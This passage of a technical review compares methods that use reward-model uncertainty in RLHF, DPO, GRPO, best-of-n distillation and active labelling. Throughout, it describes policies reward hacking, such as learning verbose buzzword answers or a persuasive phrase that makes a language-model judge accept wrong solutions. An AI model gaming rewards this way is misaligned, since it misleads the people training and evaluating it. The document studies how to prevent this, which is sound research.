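The penalty depends on the average shift g, not on each answer separately. If half of the policy's answers are unusual in one direction and half are equally unusual in the opposite one, the shifts cancel and the penalty is zero. A per-answer penalty would penalize all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule is never more pessimistic than the per-answer version. Their proof that the true reward lies inside the set assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice the researchers tuned b on validation prompts.

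The first tests of the method used 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries. Ordinary PPO overoptimised on both, while the adversarial method kept the gold reward high. During ordinary PPO, the method's uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the reward score and the gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models gave a less reliable signal, particularly on the summaries. There is little other evidence on whether uncertainty estimates still work on answers that training has changed, but the estimate and the gap may both have risen simply because the policy was moving away from its starting point.

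The second test used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the adversarial method won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarise. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogues: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
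|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |
| Adversarial method without reference answers | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |
| Per-answer penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0, 24.5 | 67, 30 |
| Per-answer penalty, three smaller reward models | 43.0, 30.5 | 77, 20 |
| Per-answer penalty, five adapters | 65.5, 19.0 | 84, 16 |

The reference answers seem to explain much of the gain on summaries. The adversarial method led ordinary PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also had the reference answers. With so few prompts, the lead over PPO with reference answers could plausibly be chance on either task, though the adversarial method was ahead on both. The two methods also used different rules for selecting the final checkpoint. PPO used the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while the adversarial method also required that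 the uncertainty had stopped rising.

The last row shows results for a method that Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains several low-rank adapters as reward models, pushes them to differ from one another, and penalises each answer for their disagreement. Against the same opponent, it did much worse than ordinary PPO. But a competing team ran this test, and the earlier study with ensembles of three found that averaging the adapters' scores worked better than using a single reward model. The poor result may come from the penalty or its settings rather than the adapters.

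### Moving less where scores are doubtful

A KL penalty charges the same price for every change in the policy, whether or not the reward model knows the answers involved. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the price by the variance of the score, so the reward for an answer becomes:

r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

PPO treats the whole expression as a reward and settles where it is equal for all answers to a prompt. Solving for the policy gives:

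π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − c) / (β · σ²(x, y)))

The constant c is set for each prompt so that the probabilities add up to one. Banerjee and Gopalan omit c from this formula, which is correct only when all the answers to a prompt have the same variance. If the variances differ, adding a point to every score would change the policy, and if the scores were negative, the formula would favour the answers with the most uncertain scores.

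Unlike a penalty on the score, the weighted KL penalty can't correct an overrated answer. In the earlier example with two answers, the familiar one scores 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.25, and the unfamiliar one scores 3.0 with a variance of 4. If the reference policy writes both equally often and β = 1, an ordinary KL penalty gives the unfamiliar answer a probability of 88%. The weighted penalty only reduces this to 78%, even though the familiar answer has the higher posterior mean. With only two answers, the one with the higher score always becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy.

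Banerjee and Gopalan analyze risk, the chance that training leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. For a version that uses squared distance instead of KL divergence, they prove that weighting by variance never raises this risk. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed errors and ignores the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. Their follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulates a choice among three answers in which the worst one has the noisiest score. Weighting reduced the risk from 39% to 0.15%.

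The first language-model experiment was less favourable. Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews by up to ten tokens. They trained 40 policies with the weighted penalty, four against each of ten reward heads, and compared them with 40 ordinary PPO policies. They tuned β to give both groups the same KL divergence and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reference policy averaged 0.19, the weighted policies 0.22 and the ordinary ones 0.34. The variance between policies was 0.012 with the weighted penalty and 0.06 without it. Although the weighted policies varied less, their average gain was so small that, if the policies' average scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of them would fall below the reference, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones.

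The follow-up trained 80 policies of each kind in seven settings, again at similar KL divergence. The GPT-2 experiment now used chat prompts and the average of the ten heads as the reward. Its weighted policies averaged 0.34 and its ordinary ones 0.31, a difference within the noise, but only 5% of the weighted policies fell below the reference, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

The other six settings used larger policies, of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but a weaker measure of the true reward. A language model gave each text an interval of plausible aesthetic ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. Training drew a random reward from the interval, and the evaluation treated the midpoint of the same model's interval as the true reward. The experiment therefore tests resistance to noise that the researchers added, and it would not detect a bias in the rating model. Average quality was again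 indistinguishable in every setting. Risk fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the two weakest.

The benefit also depends on how much the variance differs between answers. When the follow-up narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the uncertainties more alike, the ordinary policies' variance was 1.8 times that of the weighted policies, down from 4.5 times. This is expected because multiplying β by the same variance for every answer only changes β.

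More consistent results at the same average quality benefit a developer who can train only one policy, because they lower the risk. A developer who trains several policies and has a reliable way to pick the best may prefer the wider spread.

### Weighting each answer's advantage

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example of one extreme score distorting a GRPO group. The group contains four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. One answer is concise and useful, and the reward model scores it 8.0. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold text and buzzwords, and it scores 20.0. The high score raises the group's mean to 9.0, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and training makes it less likely. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66.

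The paper's reward model predicts quantiles of the ratings an answer would receive, and uses the width of a 90% interval as its measure of uncertainty. A wide interval means a high noise variance N_i for answer i. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the observed variance of its scores leaves an estimate of the real variation in quality, S:

S = max(0, variance of the scores − average of N_i) + a small constant

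A_i = S / (S + N_i) · (r_i − mean) / √S

The first factor of A_i is the shrinkage factor introduced earlier, with S as the variance of true quality. If the noise in a group exceeds the observed variation, S and all the advantages are almost zero, so the prompt has almost no effect on training. Subtracting a penalty before standardisation cannot shrink a whole group's advantages in this way.

The correction doesn't fully repair the example. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The scores have a variance of about 44, so S is about 18. The long answer's weight is 0.15, and its advantage drops from +1.66 to +0.40. But the useful answer's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9.0 and now divides by a smaller number. Using the same weights for the mean would lower it to about 6.1 and raise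 the useful answer's advantage to +0.42, still below the long answer's +0.50.

The paper also overstates the noise. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, 1.645 on each side of the mean. The paper divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles every standard deviation and quadruples every variance. With noise variances of 25 and 0.25 instead, the long answer's weight in the example would be 0.60 and its advantage +1.08, so part of the method's caution comes from this conversion. The paper presents the larger values as noise variances, although they could be defended as a safety margin.

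The intervals also reflect disagreement between raters, so the weighting has the same problem as the variance penalty in the college admissions example.

According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. But the experiments measure only how accurately the reward model predicts ratings on existing answers, and the conclusion leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. The paper also acknowledges that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy changes. The weighting formula is a reasonable proposal but still needs to be tested in a training run.

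### Checkers with known error rates

When the reward is a simple pass or fail, two numbers can describe its errors: the false positive rate ρ⁺, at which a checker accepts wrong answers, and the false negative rate ρ⁻, at which it rejects correct ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse what happens when these errors are random. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the average observed reward is:

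ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · p

If the two error rates sum to less than 1, a better policy still gets a higher average reward. The researchers prove that GRPO continues to improve on the reference policy but settles at a lower success rate than it would with a perfect checker.

Checker errors weaken the learning signal most on hard problems, with the signal measured here as the average difference in advantage between a correct and an incorrect answer. With the example checker from earlier, which is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the signal is 86% of its noise-free size when the policy succeeds on 20% of attempts, but only 50% when it succeeds on 2%. On the harder problem, false positives inflate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides.

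A correction that is right on average has to replace the observed reward with:

(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

With 5% error rates, an accepted answer then counts as 1.06 and a rejected one as −0.06. This shifts and scales every reward in a group by the same amounts. It can strengthen the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it can't change which answers training favours, and full standardisation of the corrected rewards would cancel it. If a checker's error rates are the same on all prompts, lowering β should achieve much of the same effect.

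El Mansouri and colleagues first added errors at known rates to error-free rewards in mathematics and programming, and their method recovered the lost accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model did better than it had with error-free rewards. Removing noise alone should at best match the error-free result, so part of the gain may have another cause, which the researchers suggest is a regularising effect. They then estimated an existing reward model's error rates from data and corrected for them. Compared with using the same reward model uncorrected, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

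The analysis assumes that error rates can differ between prompts but not between wrong answers to the same prompt. Real judges break this assumption because, as the researchers mention, a persuasive phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step" can make a language-model judge accept a wrong solution. A policy that learns the phrase raises the judge's false positive rate on its answers, so an estimate made before training would be too low.

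### Comparisons with simpler remedies

A developer might get the same protection from a larger KL coefficient or a better reward model, and most of the results above can't rule this out. The gold-reward test of the adversarial method used a KL coefficient of zero, to provoke as much overoptimisation as possible, so ordinary PPO had no protection. Coste and colleagues tuned the coefficient for each method, but the final policies could still differ in KL divergence. The win rates for the probabilistic reward model compare policies by training step rather than by KL divergence.

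Banerjee and Gopalan compared policies at matched KL divergence. Using uncertainty brought no clear gain in average quality in any of the seven later settings and a loss in the earlier one, but it made results more consistent. Ahmed and colleagues found that cautious reward models led to higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Their runs went well into overoptimisation, where uncertainty has more damage to prevent, whereas the GPT-2 policies in Banerjee and Gopalan's follow-up trained for only 192 steps. A developer who can see when quality peaks can stop training there, so the extra heads are most useful to someone who has no trusted measure of quality during training.

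The table above allows an indirect comparison, at similar total size, between using uncertainty and using a better reward model. The penalised ensemble combined three 3-billion-parameter reward models, about 9 billion parameters in total, with a disagreement penalty. The ordinary PPO run used a single 7-billion-parameter model. Against the adversarial method, the ensemble lost by 12.5 points on dialogues and the single model lost by 11. Both lost by 57 points on summaries. A larger reward model with no uncertainty estimate therefore did about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones.

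Uncertainty estimates that need only one reward model do better. When the uncertainty came from the reward model's last layer, the same 7-billion-parameter model beat ordinary PPO by 6.5 points on dialogues and 20 on summaries, even with a simple per-answer penalty. Only the lead on summaries is clearly larger than chance. The probabilistic reward model beat the ordinary one by 5.6 points with about the same compute, while ensembles gained at most 1.2 points with five times as much. Neither comparison holds KL divergence fixed, so a better-tuned KL penalty might account for some of these gains.

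## Distillation and training on ranked pairs

In many stages of post-training, developers use reward scores only to choose answers, or pairs of answers, and then train the policy on the chosen text. Suppose the best answer to one prompt leads the runner-up by 0.1 points, the best answer to another leads by 3, and the error in each difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With no other information, the probability that the leader is truly better is about 54% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, but both leaders usually become the same kind of training target.

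### What a selected answer or pair leaves out

Fine-tuning on selected answers raises log π(y|x) for each selected answer y, regardless of the size of its lead in reward-model score or the error in that lead. Keeping the higher-scoring answer is still the right choice for both prompts, because its expected quality is higher. But even when that answer is only slightly more likely than not to be better, training reinforces whatever feature of the text gave it the higher score.

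Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, with r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implicit reward. Its loss, with σ again the logistic function, is:

loss = −log σ(r̂_chosen − r̂_rejected)

The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, so the ideal gap for an isolated pair is infinite, whether the original lead was 0.1 or 3. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens to every pair at once if no answer appears in two pairs and the policy can set each answer's probability freely. A larger β only slows this. Some policies that minimise the loss give almost no probability to either the chosen or the rejected answers, and nearly all of it to text that appears nowhere in the data. Real networks can't set each probability separately, and developers stop training early,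 but the loss itself doesn't prevent this outcome.

Conflicting labels would limit the gap. If 54% of the labels on many similar pairs favoured one kind of answer and 46% the other, training would settle at a gap of about 0.16. Human annotators naturally produce such conflicts, but a reward model that always marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen produces none, however small the difference in scores.

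### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certain verdict with a probability q that answer A is preferred to B. With g for the gap r̂_A − r̂_B, the loss becomes:

loss = −q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

The minimum is at σ(g) = q, so the gap is finite unless q is 0 or 1. Label smoothing uses the same q, such as 0.9, for every pair. This prevents infinite gaps but treats a lead of 0.1 like a lead of 3. To distinguish them, a developer has to calculate q from the scores, and there are two natural ways to do so. The table shows the label and the resulting gap for each.

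| Score lead, standard deviation of its error | Smoothed label | Chance that A is truly better | Average predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 | 90%, gap 2.2 | 54%, gap 0.16 | 52%, gap 0.08 |
| 3, 1 | 90%, gap 2.2 | 99.9%, gap 6.6 | 93%, gap 2.6 |
| 3, 3 | 90%, gap 2.2 | 84%, gap 1.7 | 80%, gap 1.4 |

The chance that A is truly better is the wrong quantity for this loss because it measures confidence in the order, not the size of the difference. In the second row, it produces a gap of 6.6, more than twice the reward model's estimate. The last column instead averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the plausible score differences. The resulting gap is always smaller than the lead and shrinks as the error grows, so the policy reflects some of the uncertainty without any change to the algorithm. This averaging is also mildly cautious. If the lead of 3 is a posterior mean, a developer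 who wants the highest average reward should keep the gap at 3 in both of the last two rows.

### Fitting the policy to score differences

Fisch and colleagues drop the labels and fit the policy's implicit rewards to a reward model's scores:

loss = [(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) − (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]²

Leads of 0.1 and 3 now produce gaps of 0.1 and 3, which multiply the odds of the better answer by 1.1 and 20 when β = 1. The paper's first theorem shows that a policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning if the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible answer. Real datasets don't come close to that coverage, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the answers they leave out.

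This loss preserves the size of a lead but not its reliability. Averaging the loss over a posterior wouldn't help, because a squared error is smallest at the mean, and the policy would simply learn the average difference. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a set S of plausible reward models:

maximise over π, minimise over r in S: E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For any single reward function r, the exact solution π_r has value β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The least favourable reward function is therefore the one whose exact solution is closest to the reference policy π_ref. The cautious policy is that closest solution, according to the second theorem.

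Suppose the reference policy writes two answers to a prompt equally often. If one reward model gives answer A a lead of 3 and another gives it a lead of 0.1, the cautious policy adopts the lead of 0.1. If the models give A leads of +3 and −3, the cautious policy is the reference policy, which is not ideal for either model. The theorem as stated for a finite set fails in this second case, but it holds if the set also includes all weighted averages of its members.

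In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimise the smallest squared loss across the set S of reward models, plus a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π). They tested this on Reddit summaries, using preference data deliberately biased by length. A reward model trained on human preferences relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. S contained five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of wins for longer summaries.

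When longer summaries won at most half of the pairs, fitting score differences beat DPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When they won more than 60%, a single reward model did best. The five models helped because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble made from checkpoints of one training run brought no gain.

On assistant conversations without an added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO beat the starting model 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for fitting one reward model's scores and 65.8% for using an ensemble. By this comparison, nearly all of the gain over DPO came from keeping the score differences rather than from using uncertainty. Directly against DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while the single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

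In 2026, Ahmed, Wang and Wang pursued the same worst-case aim with less retraining. They showed that fine-tuning an existing DPO model can produce the optimal policy for the worst reward in an uncertainty set.

### Penalties inside the DPO loss

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, keep hard labels and add an uncertainty u for each answer. Subtracting u from the reward and repeating the derivation of DPO gives:

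loss = −log σ(r̂_chosen − r̂_rejected + u_chosen − u_rejected)

Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer less if its score is more uncertain than the rejected answer's. If both scores are equally uncertain, the uncertainties cancel and the pair keeps its full weight.

To avoid this, the researchers prefer to multiply the reward by exp(−u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss then multiplies each implicit reward by exp(u/τ). For a pair with equal uncertainties, this is the same as raising β for that pair, much like the variance-weighted KL penalty of Banerjee and Gopalan. If the factor is 1.3, the first updates on the pair are 30% larger than in ordinary DPO, and they become smaller only once the gap between the implicit rewards passes about 1.1. The effect of multiplication also depends on where the reward's zero lies, which Bradley-Terry data don't determine.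 If an uncertain answer has a negative reward, the penalty raises that reward towards zero.

The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, and five reward models that predicted human preferences with 67% accuracy on average. On 500 test prompts, the mean reward was −0.026 before preference training and −0.001 after DPO. The subtracted penalty raised it to 0.021 at best and the multiplied penalty to 0.099, with standard errors of about 0.011. The gain from multiplying is clear by this measure, but the same ensemble estimated the uncertainty and supplied the final scores. Ordinary DPO had barely changed the model, so the larger early updates may also explain part of the gain.

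### Pessimism about preferences

A policy trained on fixed pairs can learn only from answers already collected. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) apply caution while the policy generates new answers, in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They replace the score with a preference model p(y, y′), which estimates how often people would prefer y to y′. The policy competes against an opponent that generates rival answers, and an adversary shifts p in the opponent's favour as far as the preference data allow.

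This kind of pessimism can push a policy towards unfamiliar answers. For example, annotators might always prefer the first of three possible answers to the second and never see the third. In the worst case the third beats the first, so a policy that always writes the first would lose every time to an opponent that writes the third. Gupta and colleagues prove that the cautious policy hedges by writing the third answer half the time. A pessimistic reward model would instead give the third answer a low score, so the policy would avoid it.

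Their solution is to restrict the opponent to answers that the preference data cover well. The resulting policy wins at least ½ − 2√(Cε) of comparisons with any covered policy, where ε is the average disagreement between plausible preference models on pairs like those in the data, and C sets how far a covered policy may depart from the data. The bound is loose. Even with C at its minimum of 1, it guarantees a win rate of only 30% when ε = 0.01.

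The practical algorithm, P3O, alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the preference model against it, with a penalty for departing from the original preference model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, P3O won 65% of comparisons with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy, and 69% on assistant conversations, using an 8-billion-parameter one. DPO doesn't learn from new answers, so this gain need not come from pessimism.

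Nash-EMA is a closer comparison, because it also trains on new answers with a preference model but has no adversary. P3O beat it in 66% of comparisons on summaries but only 33% on conversations. Nash-EMA's conversational answers were 40% to 50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. P3O did much better when the researchers asked the judge to value conciseness as well as helpfulness.

In summarisation, an ordinary reinforcement learning method stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O did, but it wrote longer summaries and lost 63% of comparisons to P3O. Staying close to the reference policy therefore did not prevent the method from learning to write at length. This result favours adjusting caution to what the preference data support, rather than using a plain KL penalty.

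### Distilling best-of-n

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a policy to write in one attempt what best-of-n sampling would have selected. If an answer scores higher than a share p of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, and ties are rare, its target probability is:

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · n · p^(n−1)

Only the answer's rank matters. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times, whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 3. The practical version, J-BOND, which Google used for its Gemma 1.1 models, is even coarser. It compares each new answer with two others and applies a fixed penalty of about 2.8 if the new answer scores below both, no matter how small the gap.

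Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on ranks makes the method more robust to reward hacking. Ranks stop one extreme score from dominating, as the overlong answer's score did in the GRPO example. But the answer the reward model ranks first still gets the largest boost, even if that ranking is wrong.

Distillation copies such errors into the policy. In the earlier example, where the reward model gives its top score to one worthless answer in 10,000, best-of-100 selects a worthless answer about 1% of the time, and a policy that copies it perfectly writes one just as often. A developer who discovers the fault can fix best-of-n by replacing the reward model, but a distilled policy has to be retrained.

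Repeating the distillation makes this worse. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-2 to its own output M times is equivalent to best-of-n with n = 2^M, and J-BOND follows this idea by distilling from a slowly moving copy of the policy. In the ideal case, ten rounds would bring the share of worthless answers to about 10%, and fourteen rounds to 81%. They acknowledge that a very large n leads to overoptimisation, but they count it as an advantage that J-BOND needs no fixed n and keeps raising the reward. Their main comparison with reinforcement learning uses scores from the same reward model that was used in training.

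Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, replace this repeated distillation with a cheaper method that needs only two sampled answers per prompt and a judge's verdict on which is better. They prove a bound on the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the trained one. Most of its terms shrink with more training rounds or more samples, but one does not:

(2/β) · δ

Here δ is the judge's largest error on any pair, with the correct verdict scored as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A judge that reverses even one pair has δ = 1, and with β = 0.1 the δ term alone is 20 nats. The bound is a worst case, but it confirms that more samples can't compensate for a faulty judge.

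WIND's squared loss could use a preference probability instead of a binary label, which would let it distinguish a 54% preference from a 99.9% one. The experiments don't isolate the effect of this change. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.20 on MT-Bench with WIND and 7.78 with a variant of J-BOND, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

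Sessa and colleagues describe their method as complementary to weight-averaged reward models, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024. A developer trains several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their weights into one model. When the models' weights differ only slightly, the score changes almost linearly with the weights, so the merged model's score is close to the average of the individual models' scores. The merged model therefore offers much of the benefit of averaging scores but needs only a single pass.

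As with Gemma 3's reward model, the merged model's single score doesn't show whether the original models disagreed. Under the linear approximation, merging the ten reward models from the earlier example, eight with a score of 2 and two with −1, produces the same score as merging ten models that all gave 1.4. A developer who keeps the separate models can still calculate the spread later, but has to run all of them. Averaging produced most of the gain from ensembles in best-of-n, so losing the spread may matter little there, but a later stage that filters or weights training examples could have used it.

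### From teacher to student

When a student copies a finished teacher's probabilities, it loses any estimate of how reliable the reward was, even if that estimate shaped the teacher. A teacher trained on a score of 1.0 minus an uncertainty penalty of 0.5 has the same probabilities as one trained on a well-established score of 0.5. The student can reproduce the teacher's caution, but it can't distinguish an answer with a high but uncertain score from one with a reliably mediocre score. This matters if the student is too small to copy everything and the developer has to decide which answers to weight most.

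Several recent methods do more than copy the teacher, but they do not pass on reward uncertainty. *RM-Distiller* (2026), which trains a reward model on another language model's judgements, preserves the size of quality differences and, when reliable labels exist, keeps only the pairs on which the teacher agrees with the original labels. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) multiplies the teacher's probabilities by exp(r/β), and proves that this target is at least as good as the teacher when r is the measure of quality. If r came from the reward model that had already trained the teacher with the same β, its errors would count twice. At β = 1, the odds of an answer overrated by half a point would be 2.7 times too high instead of 1.6 times.

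*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) finds that a common form of distillation gives unstable training signals when the teacher spreads its probability over many possible next words. This spread reflects uncertainty about wording rather than about the quality of the answer. A teacher may divide its probability between two phrasings of equal and well-established quality, or assign high probability to every word of a badly overrated answer.

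Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, come closest to passing on doubts about a score. One model acts as both teacher and student. It attempts a problem, then predicts each word of the attempt twice, once with the whole attempt in its prompt (the teacher) and once with only the question (the student). Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. A frozen copy of the original model rates each attempt from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it gives to the five ratings determine the attempt's reliability:

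reliability = (top rating − 1)/4 · (1 − entropy/log 5)

An attempt has a reliability of 1 if the judge gives a rating of 5 all the probability, and 0.75 if it gives a rating of 4 all the probability. If the judge gives 60% to 5 and 40% to 4, the reliability is only 0.58, even though the average rating of 4.6 is higher than 4. The rule therefore penalises uncertainty more than an average would. The attempt's weight in training is the mean of this reliability and a measure of how uncertain the student is about the attempt's words.

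The judge's confidence added information to its rating. On 200 attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol also rated, the judge's rating alone explained 21% of the variation in GPT's ratings, its confidence alone explained 39%, and the two together explained 59%. Average accuracy on eleven reasoning benchmarks rose from 61.56% to 70.47% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 74.59% to 76.69% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The best competing method reached 65.43% and 75.79%. The competing methods also differ in what the teacher sees, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the confidence weight. The judge is a prompted language model, and its confidence measures how decisive it is, not how far a learned reward may be from what people want.

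No published experiment appears to have passed a preference reward model's error estimate from a teacher to a student. A fair test would train four students on the same answers from one teacher, scored by one ensemble of reward models. The first student would weight all answers equally, and the second would give less weight to answers with uncertain scores. The third would use the second student's weights shuffled at random between answers, to check whether uneven weighting alone helps. The fourth would base its weights only on score differences, to separate their effect from that of uncertainty. Repeating all four with a teacher trained under an uncertainty penalty would show whether that penalty already gives the student most of the benefit. The final evaluation would have to use human judgments or checkable answers.

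## Choosing what to label and when to ask a stronger judge

An answer with an uncertain reward score is a risk when nothing later can correct the score. If the developer can still pay for a label or a better judgement, the uncertainty shows where to spend the money. In the earlier example of a familiar and an unfamiliar answer, perfectly judging only the unfamiliar one would raise the expected quality of the final choice by 0.27, compared with 0.10 for judging only the familiar one. So the answer that a pessimistic update marks down most is also the one to check first, and if it turns out to be bad, the developer has lost the price of one label.

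### What makes a comparison informative

Annotators usually compare two answers, and a label improves a reward model very little if the members of an ensemble already agree about the pair. A common rule, infomax, therefore picks the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble. This variance measures epistemic uncertainty.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a related measure to the final layer of a reward model. As with the Bayesian linear head described earlier, labels on close comparisons are more informative. Labeling a predicted tie gives about five times as much information as labeling a pair in which the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, if the difference between the two answers' embeddings is the same in both cases. But answers of nearly equal quality often have similar embeddings, which makes the label less informative.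 Shen and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that have moderate differences in reward and also cover new parts of the embedding space.

### Better labels for a fixed language model

Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) reported a very different result from choosing among newly written answers. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for a simulated annotator to compare. The annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro, and it sampled each preference with the Bradley-Terry probability. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated a small reward head, or an ensemble of ten heads, on top of the frozen Gemini Nano.

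They compared infomax with three other rules. Passive selection takes two random answers. Boltzmann selection is more likely to choose answers that a single reward model scores highly. Double Thompson sampling draws an ensemble member at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws more members until one gives a different answer the top score. In the final test, each reward model chose the highest-scoring of 100 answers to each new prompt, and the simulated annotator compared that answer with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

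Double Thompson sampling matched the performance of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann selection was the best rule without an uncertainty estimate but was still far behind. Infomax did very well at first but then fell well short of double Thompson sampling, possibly because it kept requesting labels for answers already known to be poor. Best-of-100 depends only on how well the reward model ranks the best answers, and double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on those answers. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over all held-out pairs, which may help explain why they saw no benefit.

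### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Dwaracherla and colleagues never trained the language model itself. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, from later in 2024, reported gains from Thompson sampling while the policy was also learning. The largest test so far comes from a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one simulated choice per prompt. The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team compared four methods:

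| Method | Policy that writes the answers | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A policy retrained from the start after every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The most informative pair out of 16 |

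The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small heads to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each head is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. Training on labelled pairs teaches the trained network to compensate for the random one, but not on answers unlike the labelled ones, so the heads still disagree there. For each prompt, the method considers all 120 pairs of the 16 answers and, like infomax, picks the pair with the highest variance in preference probability.

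One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The response pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The reward model can learn which answer is right from a label on the second pair, but almost nothing from a label on the first, since both responses give the same answer.

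The policy update doesn't use the variance. For a pair of answers Y and Y′, the update to the log-probability of Y is proportional to:

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

P is computed from a point score for each answer, and ε is a small positive constant that the team calls an affirmative nudge. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights. Asghari and colleagues use the ensemble only to choose which pairs to label. The policy trains on those pairs, so uncertainty influences what it learns from, but only after they are labelled. In the online method, which the information-directed one closely follows, only a quarter of the training pairs have been sent for labelling. The others are mostly the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, and the update uses their scores without adjusting for uncertainty.

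With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched offline training with 200,000. The measure was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated annotator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Since the same simulator supplied the training labels, the test can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulator's errors, or whether the reduction in labels would be as large with human annotators.

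The abstract also projects a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, which would match offline training on a billion. Nobody ran either experiment. The team fitted this curve to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If b were 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The curve also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. The true limit is probably lower, because on prompts like the one about drinking water, the trained model can at best tie with a starting model that already answers correctly.

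### Online learning, the nudge and uncertainty

The tenfold gain is the combined effect of frequent updates, the nudge and the ensemble, none of which the offline method has. Without the nudge, frequent updates improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse final policy.

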